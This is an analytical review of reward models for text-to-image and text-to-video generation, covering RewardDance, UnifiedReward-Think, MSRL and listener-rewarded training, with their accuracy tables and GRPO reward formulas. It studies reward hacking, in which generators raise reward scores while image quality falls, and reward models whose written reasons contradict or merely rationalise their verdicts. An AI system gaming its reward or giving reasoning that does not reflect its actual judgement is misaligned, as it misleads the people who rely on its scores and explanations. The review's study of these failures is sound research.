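Wu and colleagues trained RewardDance on five sizes of InternVL, a family of open VLMs. In the table, "familiar" accuracy is measured on 2,500 pairs held out from the training data, and "unfamiliar" accuracy on over 4,000 pairs from public datasets. The image columns give the human alignment score after reinforcement learning. For ByteDance's Seedance 1.0, the video column gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the trained generator minus the percentage in which they preferred the original.

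| Reward model | Familiar pairs, % | Unfamiliar pairs, % | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 | Text-to-video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 | – |
| 1B | 64.7 | 69.1 | 70.7 | 74.9 | +28 |
| 2B | 69.4 | 69.6 | 72.4 | 75.3 | +32 |
| 4B | 65.4 | 71.9 | 72.2 | 79.5 | +41 |
| 8B | 74.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 | 81.6 | +45 |
| 26B | 78.4 | 80.9 | 73.6 | 84.8 | +49 |

Seedream kept gaining as the reward model grew. FLUX got most of its gain from the 2B reward model, and moving from that to the 26B one added 1.2 points. A version of Seedream with about a fifth of the parameters also gained less from the last increase in reward model size, going from 65.5 to 67.3. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger generators need larger reward models. Using the pointwise variant to select among unfinished images, without training the generator, raised Seedream's score from 74.1 to 75.1 with the 1B reward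 model and to 80.5 with the 26B one.

Preference accuracy did not reliably predict these gains. The 4B reward model was four points less accurate than the 2B model on familiar pairs, yet Seedream scored 4.2 points higher with the 4B model. Wu and colleagues recommend accuracy on unfamiliar pairs as a better guide, but the 4B and 8B models were almost equally accurate on those pairs, and Seedream still scored 2.1 points higher with the 8B model.

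All five models use the "yes" format, so the experiment can't show that the format is the reason larger models do better. Models with scoring heads also improve with size. HPSv3 was far more accurate with 7 billion parameters than with 2 billion, and Lian and colleagues report gains for their scoring head from 1 billion to 8 billion, with diminishing returns at 14 billion.

The choice of reference images also affected the results. Seedream scored 83.6 with the two best of 16 candidates as references, 82.7 with two unselected images, and 80.6 with the two worst of 16. A likely reason is that the reward saturates when the references are weak, because almost every new image then gets a confident "yes". The slope of a sigmoid is $P(1-P)$, which falls from 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 to about 0.01 at 0.99, leaving the generator very little gradient to learn from.

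Training the reward model on written reasons raised Seedream's score from 81.6 to 83.6. The score for the 8B model in the table is also 81.6, so this gain is nearly two thirds of the gain from moving to the 26B model.

### Reasons that come after the score

A larger ByteDance model, SEED-VL 1.5, wrote the reasons. In one example, the reason is that the dog in image 1 has black ears although the prompt specified white. Wu and colleagues prepared the data in two formats, one with the reasons before the "yes" or "no" and one with them after. To train the generator, they use the answer-first format for efficiency and take only the probability of "yes".

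RewardDance computes the probability of "yes" before it writes any reasons, so the reasons don't affect the reward. In generator training, it doesn't need to write them at all. Wu and colleagues say that the reasoning data makes the judgements interpretable, but a developer who looks at the reward during training sees only a number, as with HPSv3.

The developer could let the model continue after its answer and read the reasons it gives, which might well help to find faults in an image. But the model would write those reasons after answering, and it might defend the opposite answer just as fluently. The developer could test this by forcing the model to begin with "no" and checking whether it gives equally confident reasons. Wu and colleagues report neither such a test nor any measure of how often the reasons are true.

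The two-point gain may arise because the model has to represent the colour of the ears internally to predict a sentence about black ears, and the "yes" probability can draw on the same representation. The larger model's data may also have provided more training or cleaner labels, and the ablation doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, the gain comes from learning to write reasons, not from writing them at scoring time. It is therefore not evidence for or against the claim, made for the later design RationalRewards, that written reasoning itself resists hacking.

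### Does high variance mean no hacking?

Wu and colleagues say they "resolve" reward hacking, and their main evidence is the variance of the reward over windows of 1,000 training steps. They take low variance to mean that the generator has collapsed into making uniform images that score well, and high variance to mean that it is still exploring. Late in training, the rewards nearly stop varying with 1B and 2B reward models but still vary widely with the 26B model. At 2B, the rewards also vary more with the "yes" format than with a scoring head.

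But the variance is calculated from the scores, not the images, and it can fall without any hacking because probabilities close to 1 have little room to vary. If their mean is $m$, their variance is at most $m(1-m)$, which is 0.25 for a mean of 0.5 but less than 0.05 for a mean of 0.95. A generator that had really learned to make better images than its references every time would show the same drop.

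Variance can also stay high while a generator hacks the reward. Suppose the generator adds decorative sparks to every picture, and the reward model gives 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the other half. The variance is 0.16, well above the maximum possible for an honest generator with a mean score of 0.95. Variance is also a poor way to compare a scoring head with the "yes" format, because a head's scores have no fixed scale and their variance depends on the units.

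Wu and colleagues cite *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), which proves that low reward variance slows a common form of reinforcement learning. It also finds that variance is not tied to accuracy, so high variance can help a generator raise its reward faster even if the reward is inaccurate.

Lian and colleagues treat high variance in the scores of good videos as a cause of hacking, because GRPO then strongly favours the few with unusually high scores. They trained a reward model to give good videos similar scores. Its accuracy hardly changed, but the generator's motion score rose from 0.17 to 0.33, and its score on a separate test of how realistic people look rose from 0.869 to 0.900. This undermines the assumption that more variance is healthier. It doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues' measurements, because Lian and colleagues looked at variance among videos for one prompt,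 while a window of 1,000 steps presumably covers many prompts.

The human evaluations are better evidence. If the generators had only learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, their alignment scores should have stalled or fallen, but they rose as the reward model got larger. On GenEval, FLUX.1-dev rose from 0.66 to 0.75 and Seedream from 0.69 to 0.79. However, an image can match the prompt and still be malformed or look like all the others. Wu and colleagues also give only one human score per training run, which wouldn't show whether quality declined late in training while the reward kept rising. They call scoring heads very susceptible to hacking, yet the generators trained with one scored within a point of those trained with the pointwise "yes" variant, so either the hacking was mild or the alignment score doesn't reflect it.

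*GARDO* (2025) checks for reward hacking more directly by measuring image diversity and scoring the images with metrics that the generator did not train on. One of its baselines got a high reward but scored poorly on HPSv3, aesthetics and diversity.

Nobody outside ByteDance appears to have repeated the variance experiment or tested RewardDance's largest models for reward hacking. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) objects that RewardDance adjusts the reward's statistics but leaves the reward model's underlying weaknesses in place. It makes this objection in its literature review and offers no experiment to support it.

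Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro with ORM, a pointwise reward that, like RewardDance, uses the probability of an answer token. The ORM score rose steadily while separate measures of human preference, aesthetics and image quality fell, and the images had faults such as duplicated limbs and distorted objects. Hong and colleagues then used ORM to score 202 pairs, each with one clean image and one with visible faults. ORM gave the clean image a higher score in 39 pairs, the faulty image a higher score in 14, and both the same score in 149.

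Their remedy was to ask a VLM whether an image contained unrealistic artefacts and use the probability of the token "no" as the score. They refined the wording of the question automatically on about 200 labelled images. The clean image scored higher in 161 of the 202 pairs. On a separate benchmark, the generator's realism was 0.355 before training, 0.475 after training with ORM alone, and 0.560 when they added the new score as a second reward. ORM alone had therefore not made the images worse on every measure.

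## UnifiedReward-Think: written reasoning before the verdict

UnifiedReward-Think, which appeared in May 2025, writes a long comparison before giving its verdict, so the text could in principle change the outcome. RewardDance writes its reasons after the "yes" or "no", too late to affect the score. UnifiedReward-Think builds on two reward models that wrote shorter reasons, LiFT-Critic and UnifiedReward. Yibin Wang of Fudan University is the first author of all three papers.

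### Short justifications

LiFT-Critic is a VLM that judges generated videos. In *LiFT*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained it on about 10,000 human annotations. Ten students rated videos "Good", "Normal" or "Bad" on fit with the prompt, smoothness of motion and visual fidelity, and wrote a reason for each rating. The model learned to produce both the label and the reason. To train a generator, the team converts the labels to 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05 and averages them over the three dimensions, so a video with one of each gets 0.38. The average can take only ten values, and the written reasons are not used to calculate it.

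Learning to write reasons made the labels more accurate. On held-out annotations, the 40-billion-parameter version got 93.6% of labels right when trained with reasons and 87.1% when trained without them. The 13-billion-parameter version got 87.7% right with reasons and 80.2% without, so adding reasons helped it about as much as tripling its size.

Earlier versions of the model helped produce these test labels, though. As quality control, Yibin Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on half of the annotations and compared its labels with the human labels on the other half. People then settled the disagreements. A later version of the model relabelled annotations that the team had first thrown out. The test set came from this corrected data, so a high score partly measures agreement with those earlier versions. LiFT-Critic did much worse on outside benchmarks, ranking 60.1% of decided video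 pairs correctly on GenAI-Bench and 58.3% on VideoGen-RewardBench. Its coarse labels, and the many ties they cause, partly explain this.

UnifiedReward extended the approach to more tasks. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, trained LLaVA-OneVision, an open seven-billion-parameter VLM, on 236,000 examples from existing datasets. The examples cover generated images and videos as well as written answers to questions about images and videos. The model can score one output or compare two. Training on all the tasks together helped. The full model reached 70.9% on GenAI-Bench images, while a version trained only on generated images reached 64.0%, or 65.0% when trained for as many steps as the full model.

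Written reasons were a minor part of this training. The model learned to write them only where a source dataset already included them. The paper names two such datasets, LiFT's and LLaVA-Critic. Together they supplied 70,000 of the examples, and neither contains judgements of generated images. UnifiedReward answers in about one second, or about three if it also writes a brief rationale.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* that reward models of this kind often give inaccurate rewards because they answer without reasoning or reason too shallowly. They trained UnifiedReward to write a long chain of thought before each verdict.

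### Learning to reason in three stages

The first stage, which the team calls a cold start, teaches UnifiedReward the format of a written comparison rather than better judgement. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote comparisons for 5,000 pairs of generated images, and UnifiedReward learned to imitate them. Each comparison scores both images on one dimension at a time, adds up the scores and names the winner. Chenglong Wang and colleagues, who developed MSRL, measured GPT-4o's accuracy on GenAI-Bench at 59.6% for images and 63.5% for video, well below UnifiedReward's 70.9% and 77.2%.

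In the second stage, rejection sampling, the model writes its reasoning for a much larger set of human-labelled pairs, now from all four kinds of task. The developers keep the outputs whose verdict matches the human label and fine-tune the model on them. Since there are only two possible verdicts, a model that guesses at random would match about half the labels, and its reasoning for those correct guesses would also become training data.

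The pairs that the model got wrong go to the third stage, reinforcement learning with GRPO. For each pair, the model writes eight outputs, each of which can earn one point for its format and one for its verdict. GRPO then converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the output did than the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}$$

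Suppose all eight outputs are well formatted and three have the correct verdict. Three of them earn 2 points and five earn 1, so the mean is 1.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The correct outputs get an advantage of about +1.29 and the incorrect ones about −0.77. Training then makes the tokens in the first three outputs more likely and those in the other five less likely. In its usual form, the objective is

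$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\Big)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the reward model in training and $\rho_i$ is the probability it now gives to output $i$, divided by the probability when it wrote that output. The clipping keeps each update small. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a correct output has become 20% more likely, making it more likely still gains nothing until the model writes new outputs. The last term is the same kind of penalty for drift as in generator training.

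The advantage depends only on differences within the group. If every output is well formatted, the format point cancels out. If all eight verdicts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. If only one verdict is right, that output gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. A rare success therefore has the largest effect, whether it came from a careful comparison or a lucky guess.

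The calculation also doesn't account for the reasoning behind a correct verdict. In the example with the red cube and two blue balls, one output might choose image A because image B has a third ball. Another might choose A based on the false claim that it has better light. If both are among the three correct outputs above, both get an advantage of +1.29. The advantage applies to every token, so training makes the false claim about the light more likely along with the verdict.

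Training on the pairs that the model got wrong focuses on where it can improve most, but it also selects for labelling mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the human labels are wrong and that the model would agree with a perfect label 80% of the time. It would then disagree with the given label on 26% of pairs: 18% where the model is wrong and 8% where the label is wrong. Almost a third of the pairs in the last stage would therefore have a wrong label, and on those pairs GRPO would reward the model for reasoning that leads to the wrong answer. Any method that selects pairs by disagreement has this problem to some degree.

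### What each stage added

The model had no tied pairs in its training data, so the relevant figures are those that exclude ties. On the video part of GenAI-Bench, they are:

| Version | Preference accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| UnifiedReward, the starting point | 77.2 |
| After the cold start | 75.3 |
| After rejection sampling | 78.9 |
| After GRPO | 82.3 |
| GRPO trained without written reasoning | 78.4 |

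Accuracy on video fell by almost two points when the model first learned to write long comparisons. It had seen only pairs of images at that stage, which may explain some of the loss, but evidently writing long comparisons did not by itself make it a better judge. Most of the improvement came with GRPO. The gain on images was much smaller, with the whole pipeline raising accuracy from 70.9% to 72.5%.

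The last row of the table is the best evidence that reasoning matters in training, since GRPO without it ended 3.9 points lower. There are two possible explanations, and the ablation doesn't show which is right. One is that comparing the candidates in writing leads to better verdicts. The other is that reasoning makes the samples more varied, which GRPO needs. Without reasoning, an output contains little more than the name of the winner. If the model gives the right answer a probability of only 5%, all eight samples will be wrong about two times in three, and the model learns nothing from that pair. When the model writes a comparison first, different samples can focus on different details and reach different verdicts. If that raised the chance of a right answer to 30%, only 6% of groups would be entirely wrong. Written reasoning could then improve training a great deal even if its content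 were often poor.

The gain also varies by benchmark. On VideoGen-RewardBench, accuracy rose only from 79.3% to 80.5%. On ImageRewardDB, Su and colleagues found that UnifiedReward-Think scored 53.6%, lower than the 60.0% scored by the model it started from.

A better backbone without long reasoning raised GenAI-Bench scores at least as much as long reasoning did. Yibin Wang and colleagues also trained UnifiedReward on Qwen2.5-VL, a stronger VLM, and the seven-billion-parameter version reached 82.5% on video and 76.0% on images. That matches the gain from all three training stages on video and is more than three times the gain on images. The 32-billion-parameter version reached 85.9% and 79.0%. Long reasoning might well improve these models too, and the developers have since used newer backbones, such as Qwen3.5 in the four-billion-parameter *UnifiedReward-Think-qwen35-4b* on Hugging Face.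 But a developer with an older model and a limited budget should probably replace the backbone first.

### The same model without its reasoning

The trained model can also answer directly, without the comparison. Yibin Wang and colleagues measured its accuracy both ways, again on GenAI-Bench without ties.

| Model | Video, % | Images, % |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 77.2 | 70.9 |
| UnifiedReward-Think, answering directly | 81.6 | 71.9 |
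| UnifiedReward-Think, reasoning first | 82.3 | 72.5 |

Without written reasoning, the model keeps 4.4 of the 5.1 points it gained on video and 1.0 of the 1.6 points it gained on images. The remaining 0.7 points on video come to about 13 of the benchmark's pairs at most.

The team thinks that by learning to compare two videos step by step in writing, the model became able to do something similar without writing, which they call implicit reasoning. The result does show that training with reasoning improved the model's verdicts as well as its written explanations. When it answers directly, the model is 3.2 points more accurate on video than the version that went through GRPO without reasoning. Learning to write reasons also improved the scores of LiFT-Critic and RewardDance.

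However, "internalised" is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The model would also have improved at answering directly if written comparisons mainly gave GRPO more varied samples to learn from. In that case, its internal process could differ from the comparisons it writes. For example, it might have become better at recognising unstable motion while still writing mostly about lighting and composition.

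On either reading, if the model is almost as accurate without the text, it may already favour one video before it starts to write. That makes it harder to treat the text as the explanation of the verdict.

Despite their similar accuracy, the two modes could still give different verdicts on many pairs. The model is wrong on 17.7% of video pairs when it reasons first and on 18.4% when it answers directly. The verdicts could differ on as few as 0.7% of pairs if the errors overlap as much as possible, or on as many as 36.1% if they don't overlap at all. At the high end, the written reasoning would change more than a third of all verdicts, but about as often for the worse as for the better. The true figure is probably much nearer the low end, because a difficult pair is difficult with or without written reasoning. Comparing the verdicts pair by pair would show how often they differ. To test whether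 the content of the text matters, a researcher could change a score in the middle of a comparison and let the model continue from there.

*Omni-Reward* (2025) finds something similar in other generative reward models, comparing their accuracy when they give a preference directly and when they write a critique first. Writing first made the weaker models more accurate, but it gave the stronger ones little or no benefit and sometimes made them slightly worse. The paper suggests this is because strong models already reason well enough internally, which is close to Yibin Wang and colleagues' view and equally hard to confirm from accuracy alone.

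Written reasoning also slows inference, which the UnifiedReward-Think paper lists among its limitations. At UnifiedReward's speeds, comparing every pair among eight images takes 28 seconds with direct answers and 84 seconds with brief rationales, and a long chain of thought takes longer still. A developer could reasonably use direct answers to train a generator and turn on the reasoning to inspect individual cases. The reasoning would then come from a separate judgement, which might reach a different verdict from the one that produced the reward.

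### Does a correct verdict validate the reasoning?

Rejection sampling and GRPO both treat an output as good if its verdict is right. In an appendix, Yibin Wang and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable way to select good reasoning because the verdict depends on the analysis. The model scores both candidates on each dimension, adds up the scores and picks the candidate with the higher total. If the analysis behind the scores were wrong, the totals should usually favour the wrong candidate.

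The argument is partly convincing, because explicit scores are more specific than a paragraph of general praise, and gross errors in them will often change the winner. But it assumes that each step follows from the one before, which the training reward doesn't check. Image A wins on both of the invented score sheets below for the cube and the balls.

| | Fit with prompt | Realism | Beauty | Total |
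|---|---|---|---|---|
| First output, image A | 9 | 6 | 5 | 20 |
| First output, image B | 4 | 6 | 8 | 18 |
| Second output, image A | 6 | 8 | 9 | 23 |
| Second output, image B | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 |

The first output correctly picks A because it fits the prompt better, despite its dull look. The second reverses the comparison on both prompt fit and beauty, but the errors cancel and A still wins. Both outputs earn two points. This can easily happen because three scores from 1 to 10 for each image allow a million possible score sheets, and nearly half of them make A the winner. A correct verdict rules out the rest, but gives little information about which of the remaining sheets describes the images.

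The steps can also contradict each other. The text might note the third ball and still give image B a high score for fit, the total might not equal the sum of the scores, or the verdict might go to the image with the lower total. An output with any of these faults still earns full marks if it has the right format and the right winner. A short program could catch the last two faults, and making the format point depend on that check would add almost no work. Checking whether image B has three balls would take another model or a person.

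The direct-answer result also weakens the argument. When UnifiedReward-Think answers directly, it picks the right video almost as often without writing any scores or totals. So it can reach a verdict without written addition. It could do the same when it does write scores, choosing numbers that fit the verdict, and nothing in the reward discourages this.

Work on other kinds of visual reasoning suggests that the problem is real and a separate reward can reduce it. *SAIL-RL* (2025), which trains VLMs to solve problems, adds a reward for the quality of the thinking. With that reward, the reasoning and the answer stayed almost perfectly aligned, but they diverged late in training when only the answer was rewarded. *CORA* (2026) trains a small model to judge whether the reasoning supports the answer, and rewards answers that pass. After this training, 7.4% of the outputs on a test of visual understanding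 were still inconsistent. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the share was 5.9%, but the answers were 2.9 points less accurate. Both methods concern models that answer questions, but research on listener-rewarded training has measured the same kind of disagreement in image reward models.

### MSRL: learning to judge from text

Training of this kind needs many human-labelled pairs of images and videos. MSRL, from March 2026, trains mostly on text instead. Chenglong Wang and colleagues, at Northeastern University in China and ByteDance, reasoned that much of what a judge must learn, such as comparing two candidates against an instruction, doesn't depend on pictures.

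Training had four stages. The first fine-tuned a VLM on 40,000 text-only comparisons with written rationales. The second ran GRPO on 400,000 text-only preferences, with the VLM's image encoder frozen. The third used about 20,000 preferences about images and videos, but replaced each picture or clip with a caption by GPT-5. In this stage the model also earned 0.2 points for correctly naming the type of task, such as image generation, before it began to reason. The fourth used about 20,000 examples with the actual images and videos.

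Between the caption and image stages, another step teaches the model to transfer its reasoning from captions to images. The model receives both the images and their captions and writes several rationales. The team takes the majority verdict as the label, discards rationales that disagree with it or break the format, and keeps the remaining one in which the model has the highest confidence. The model then learns to write the caption and the chosen rationale from the images alone. This selection doesn't use human labels, so when the majority is wrong, a rationale for the wrong verdict becomes a training example.

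Chenglong Wang and colleagues compared MSRL with two simpler models that they trained on the same labelled images and videos. One had a scoring head, and the other learned, from data without rationales, to predict the preferred candidate as a token. The table gives preference accuracy in per cent.

| Backbone and design | GenAI-Bench, images | GenAI-Bench, video | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
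| 4B, scoring head | 69.0 | 76.4 | 73.2 |
| 4B, predicted token | 62.3 | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| 4B, MSRL | 70.4 | 80.6 | 78.5 |
| 8B, scoring head | 72.3 | 70.3 | 76.4 |
| 8B, predicted token | 70.2 | 68.3 | 78.2 |
| 8B, MSRL | 75.7 | 81.4 | 80.1 |

MSRL did best in every column at both sizes. Its largest gain over the token model was 13.1 points, on GenAI-Bench video at 8B, but the same gain at 4B was only 4.7 points. Both simpler models scored lower on that test at 8B than at 4B, which suggests that something went wrong with the larger ones and makes the 13.1-point gain look less impressive. Sampling 16 outputs from the 8B model and taking a majority vote added between 0.2 and 1.9 points on these tests and took 16 times the compute for generation.

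The scoring head beat the predicted token in five of the six comparisons. As with RewardDance, there is little evidence that a generative format is better in itself. MSRL's advantage may come from the written reasoning or from the 400,000 additional preferences. The comparison doesn't separate the two because no model was trained on the text data without writing rationales.

An ablation shows how much the text data mattered, but only on VL-RewardBench, which tests judgements of written answers about images. The full 8B model scored 75.9%, compared with 66.6% for the token model. It scored 68.8% without the text-only stage and 72.6% without the final stage on images. The model apparently learned most of what this benchmark tests before any reinforcement learning on images.

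MSRL therefore makes this kind of training much easier to scale up, but the reward still covers only the format, the verdict and the type of task. One output that Chenglong Wang and colleagues present as a success contradicts itself. The question is what protects a building from the people outside, and both candidate answers mention a barrier. Answer A adds that construction may be under way. The model's feedback criticises A for speculating about construction, then a few lines later prefers A for avoiding unnecessary assumptions. Because A was the right choice, this output would still have earned the full reward in training.

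## Listener-rewarded training: when the reasons and the verdict disagree

Self-contradicting feedback also occurs outside MSRL. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (Gambashidze, Li and colleagues, June 2025) reports such contradictions in about one in ten outputs of an image reward model trained with GRPO. Its remedy is to use a second VLM, called the listener, to check the reasoning during training. But reasons that conflict with the verdict are only one form of inconsistency, and some apparent contradictions may not be real ones.

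### Scores that point to the other image

Suppose a reward model gives two images these invented scores and then has to pick one.

| | Fit with prompt | Realism | Beauty | Sum | Weighted 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 8 | 5 | 7 | 20 | 7.2 |
| Image B | 6 | 8 | 7 | 21 | 6.6 |

Image B has the higher unweighted sum, but image A wins with the weights in the last column. If the model picks A, its choice may contradict its own scores, or it may reflect an unstated extra weight on prompt fit. The text would be the same in both cases. Since the images tie on beauty, A wins whenever prompt fit counts more than one and a half times as much as realism. That weighting is sensible for a prompt that specifies objects and numbers.

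Some contradictions are clear even when the weights are unknown. If B had scored 8, 8 and 7, it would match or beat A on every dimension, and no sensible weighting could justify picking A. A developer can also compare verdicts across pairs. Suppose the same model elsewhere prefers an image with scores of 6, 7 and 7 to one with 9, 5 and 7. That choice makes sense only if realism counts more than one and a half times as much as fit, so no single set of weights is consistent with both verdicts. Different prompts might justify different weights, though. This ambiguity disappears if the model has a stated rule, such as the simple addition in UnifiedReward-Think's format, or explicit weights, as in some later designs.

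In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often judgements on individual dimensions agree with the overall judgement. Their data consists of written answers to questions about images, not generated images. VLM judges compared two answers overall and on the three dimensions most relevant to each question. All three dimensions matched the overall judgement in 64.3% of 414,132 samples, two matched in 26.1%, one in 9.0% and none in 0.5%. A dimension can also be a tie, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that it favoured the other answer. Two matching dimensions are a majority, so a simple count gives the overall judgement in at least 90% of the samples. At most 9.5% need some unstated weighting to explain the overall judgement or contain a real contradiction.

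A general impression can spread to every score (the halo effect), so high agreement isn't necessarily a good sign. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) measured this in a VLM that judged generated videos. The correlation between its scores for reasoning and for consistency over time was 0.770 when it gave all its scores in one answer, but 0.384 when it scored each dimension in a separate call. The separate scores didn't predict human preferences any better, possibly because people's own scores are also correlated. Still, scores that a model writes together are not independent evidence for its verdict.

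For videos with sound, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *VA-Judger*, compared a model's dimension scores with people's reasons. Annotators chose the better of two clips and marked the dimensions that had decided it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote scored comparisons for 9,146 pairs of similar quality. The team kept a comparison only if it had the right format, reached the right verdict and scored the preferred clip strictly higher on every marked dimension. Of the comparisons, 4,436 (49%) passed. In a separate pilot with 200 such pairs, Gemini's verdict had matched the human choice 60% of the time. If that rate held for the full set, about one in five of its correct verdicts failed on the dimension scores or the format, though this estimate is rough because the pilot was small.

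Huang and colleagues then trained their own model on both kinds of label. In the GRPO stage, half of the reward depends on the verdict, and the other half is the share of marked dimensions on which the preferred clip scores higher. A correct verdict therefore earns 0.5 instead of 1 if the other clip scores higher on every marked dimension. The trained model reached 68.4% preference accuracy, compared with 57.8% for the model it started from. Huang and colleagues don't report how often its scores still contradict its verdict, or how much of the gain came from the dimension reward.

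### Verdicts that change with the procedure

A rationale can agree with its verdict and still be wrong about the picture. *ImagenWorld* (2026) comes close to measuring this by comparing a VLM's scores with human ratings of generated images. The VLM agreed with people fairly well on prompt relevance and aesthetic quality, but it was too lenient about visible defects such as unreadable text, glitches at the edges of objects and misaligned layouts. Although the comparison covers scores rather than written reasons, a judge that misses garbled text when scoring will probably leave it out of its reasons too.

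The same model can also reach different verdicts on the same pair, because VLMs usually sample their output at random. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) ran Qwen3-VL 8B five times on several benchmarks and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement between runs and about 0 for chance agreement. On GenAI-Bench, alpha was 0.86 when the model compared two outputs directly and 0.73 when it scored them separately. On the image-editing benchmark GEdit-Bench, the figures were 0.66 and 0.52. If each output won half the time and there were no ties, an alpha of 0.86 would mean two runs disagree on about 7% of pairs.

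*Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) found that most VLMs changed their ranking across three runs on fewer than 10% of image pairs, and the most consistent model, Claude, on 1% to 2%. Averages are steadier than single verdicts. *MultiBanana* (2025) found standard errors of at most 0.034 over three runs in the total scores for one image generator. Stable totals are enough to rank generators, but reinforcement learning uses the score of each image.

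Presentation order is harder to assess, because the usual precautions hide its effect. Li and colleagues run each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) randomises the order. Both methods stop a preference for one position from favouring a particular candidate, but neither gives the share of verdicts that change when the images are swapped. Multimodal RewardBench 2 counts both orders, but its accuracy figures don't show this share either. A judge with 80% accuracy could be wrong in both orders on 20% of pairs and right in both on the rest, or it could change its verdict with the order on 40% of pairs and be right in both orders on the rest.

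Pointwise scores and pairwise choices from the same model disagree quite often. Li and colleagues tested a version of UnifiedReward built on Qwen3-VL-8B both ways. On GenAI-Bench video, it ranked 69.1% of pairs correctly by scoring each video alone and 78.6% by comparing them, so the two methods must have given different results on at least 9.5% of pairs. On one image-editing benchmark, comparison was slightly worse, at 73.3% against 75.0%. Some of these differences may be ties rather than reversals because, as Su and colleagues point out, UnifiedReward can only give whole-number ratings when it scores one image at a time.

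Even the list of permitted answers affects a model's accuracy. When Li and colleagues let Qwen3-VL 8B call a tie, it did so on almost 40% of the pairs where people had seen a clear winner. Its accuracy on all such pairs was 54.9%, compared with 83.9% when it had to choose.

### How the listener enters the reward

Gambashidze and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and trained it on a random 16% of HPDv2, or about 128,000 pairs of images. For each pair, the model writes ten outputs, each with reasoning followed by a verdict. The listener, whose weights don't change, receives the prompt, both images and the reasoning, but not the final answer. It then gives a probability $p$ to the image that people preferred. The reward is

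$$r = r_{\mathrm{fmt}} + 0.5\, r_{\mathrm{acc}} + 0.5\,\max(0,\; p - 0.5)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{fmt}}$ is 1 for the right format and $r_{\mathrm{acc}}$ is 1 for the right verdict. For outputs in the right format, this works out as follows.

| Verdict | Listener's probability for the preferred image | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 1.70 |
| Right | 0.3 | 1.50 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | 1.20 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 1.00 |

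The formula compares the reasoning and the verdict separately with the human label, not with each other. An output whose reasoning supports the right image but whose verdict is wrong receives a reward of 1.20, while one whose reasoning and verdict agree on the wrong image receives 1.00. Training should still reduce contradictions, because the reward is highest when the reasoning and the verdict both point to the right image.

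The listener receives the images as well as the text, so its probability partly reflects its own assessment of the images. GRPO mostly removes this problem because all ten outputs concern the same pair. If the listener ignored the text, it would give the same $p$ for every output, and the term would cancel when GRPO subtracts the group average. *RationalRewards* (2026) uses a stricter test to filter its training data, requiring a model to recover the preference from the rationale alone.

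The listener also provides a signal where ordinary GRPO has none. Suppose all ten verdicts are right, and the listener gives the preferred image a probability of 0.9 after reading five of the outputs and 0.6 after reading the other five. The rewards are 1.70 and 1.55, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Without the listener, all ten advantages would be zero. But GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so probabilities of 0.62 and 0.60 would also give advantages of almost +1 and −1. On easy pairs, where every verdict is right, the model therefore learns only from differences in the listener's probabilities, even very small ones.

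### Fewer contradictions, and better results on new images

Gambashidze and colleagues based the method on an observation about a model trained without the listener. They measured the distance between the model's scores for two images and the scores the listener gave after reading the model's reasoning. On the ImageReward test set, accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew. They take this as evidence that the reasoning had failed to support the verdict.

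The decline doesn't prove that, because two imperfect judges are generally more reliable when they agree. The trained model was right on 67.2% of pairs. If a second judge that had read no reasoning were right on 55.4%, the accuracy of the untrained model, and the two judges' errors were independent, the trained model would be right on 72% of the pairs where they agreed and 62% of those where they disagreed. Disagreement with the listener is a useful warning sign, but a listener that had never seen the reasoning could also provide one.

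The listener made almost no difference on the ImageReward test set. To save computation, Gambashidze and colleagues compared each image with one randomly chosen image for the same prompt instead of comparing every pair. Accuracy was 66.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on HPDv2, 67.2% after GRPO and 67.4% after GRPO with the listener. HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2 that writes no text, scored 66.8% in the same comparison.

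The gain was much larger on images from newer generators, such as Flux, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney v6. The images came from a public dataset with 1.2 million votes and were not in the training data. On the 5,139 pairs with the clearest majorities, accuracy rose from 72% to 76%, each with a margin of 1.2 points. Gambashidze and colleagues report gains of up to six points across the dataset. The model also did better than one trained with soft, finely graded rewards but no listener, so graded rewards alone probably don't explain the improvement.

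A text-only model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, read the reasoning and verdict in each output and checked whether they contradicted each other. On the same 5,139 pairs, the share of contradictory outputs fell from 10.1% to 8.3%, or from about 520 to about 430. The drop is too large to be sampling noise, but most of the contradictions remain. It also can't account for the whole gain in accuracy, because accuracy would have risen by only 1.8 points even if every contradiction that disappeared had turned a wrong verdict into a right one.

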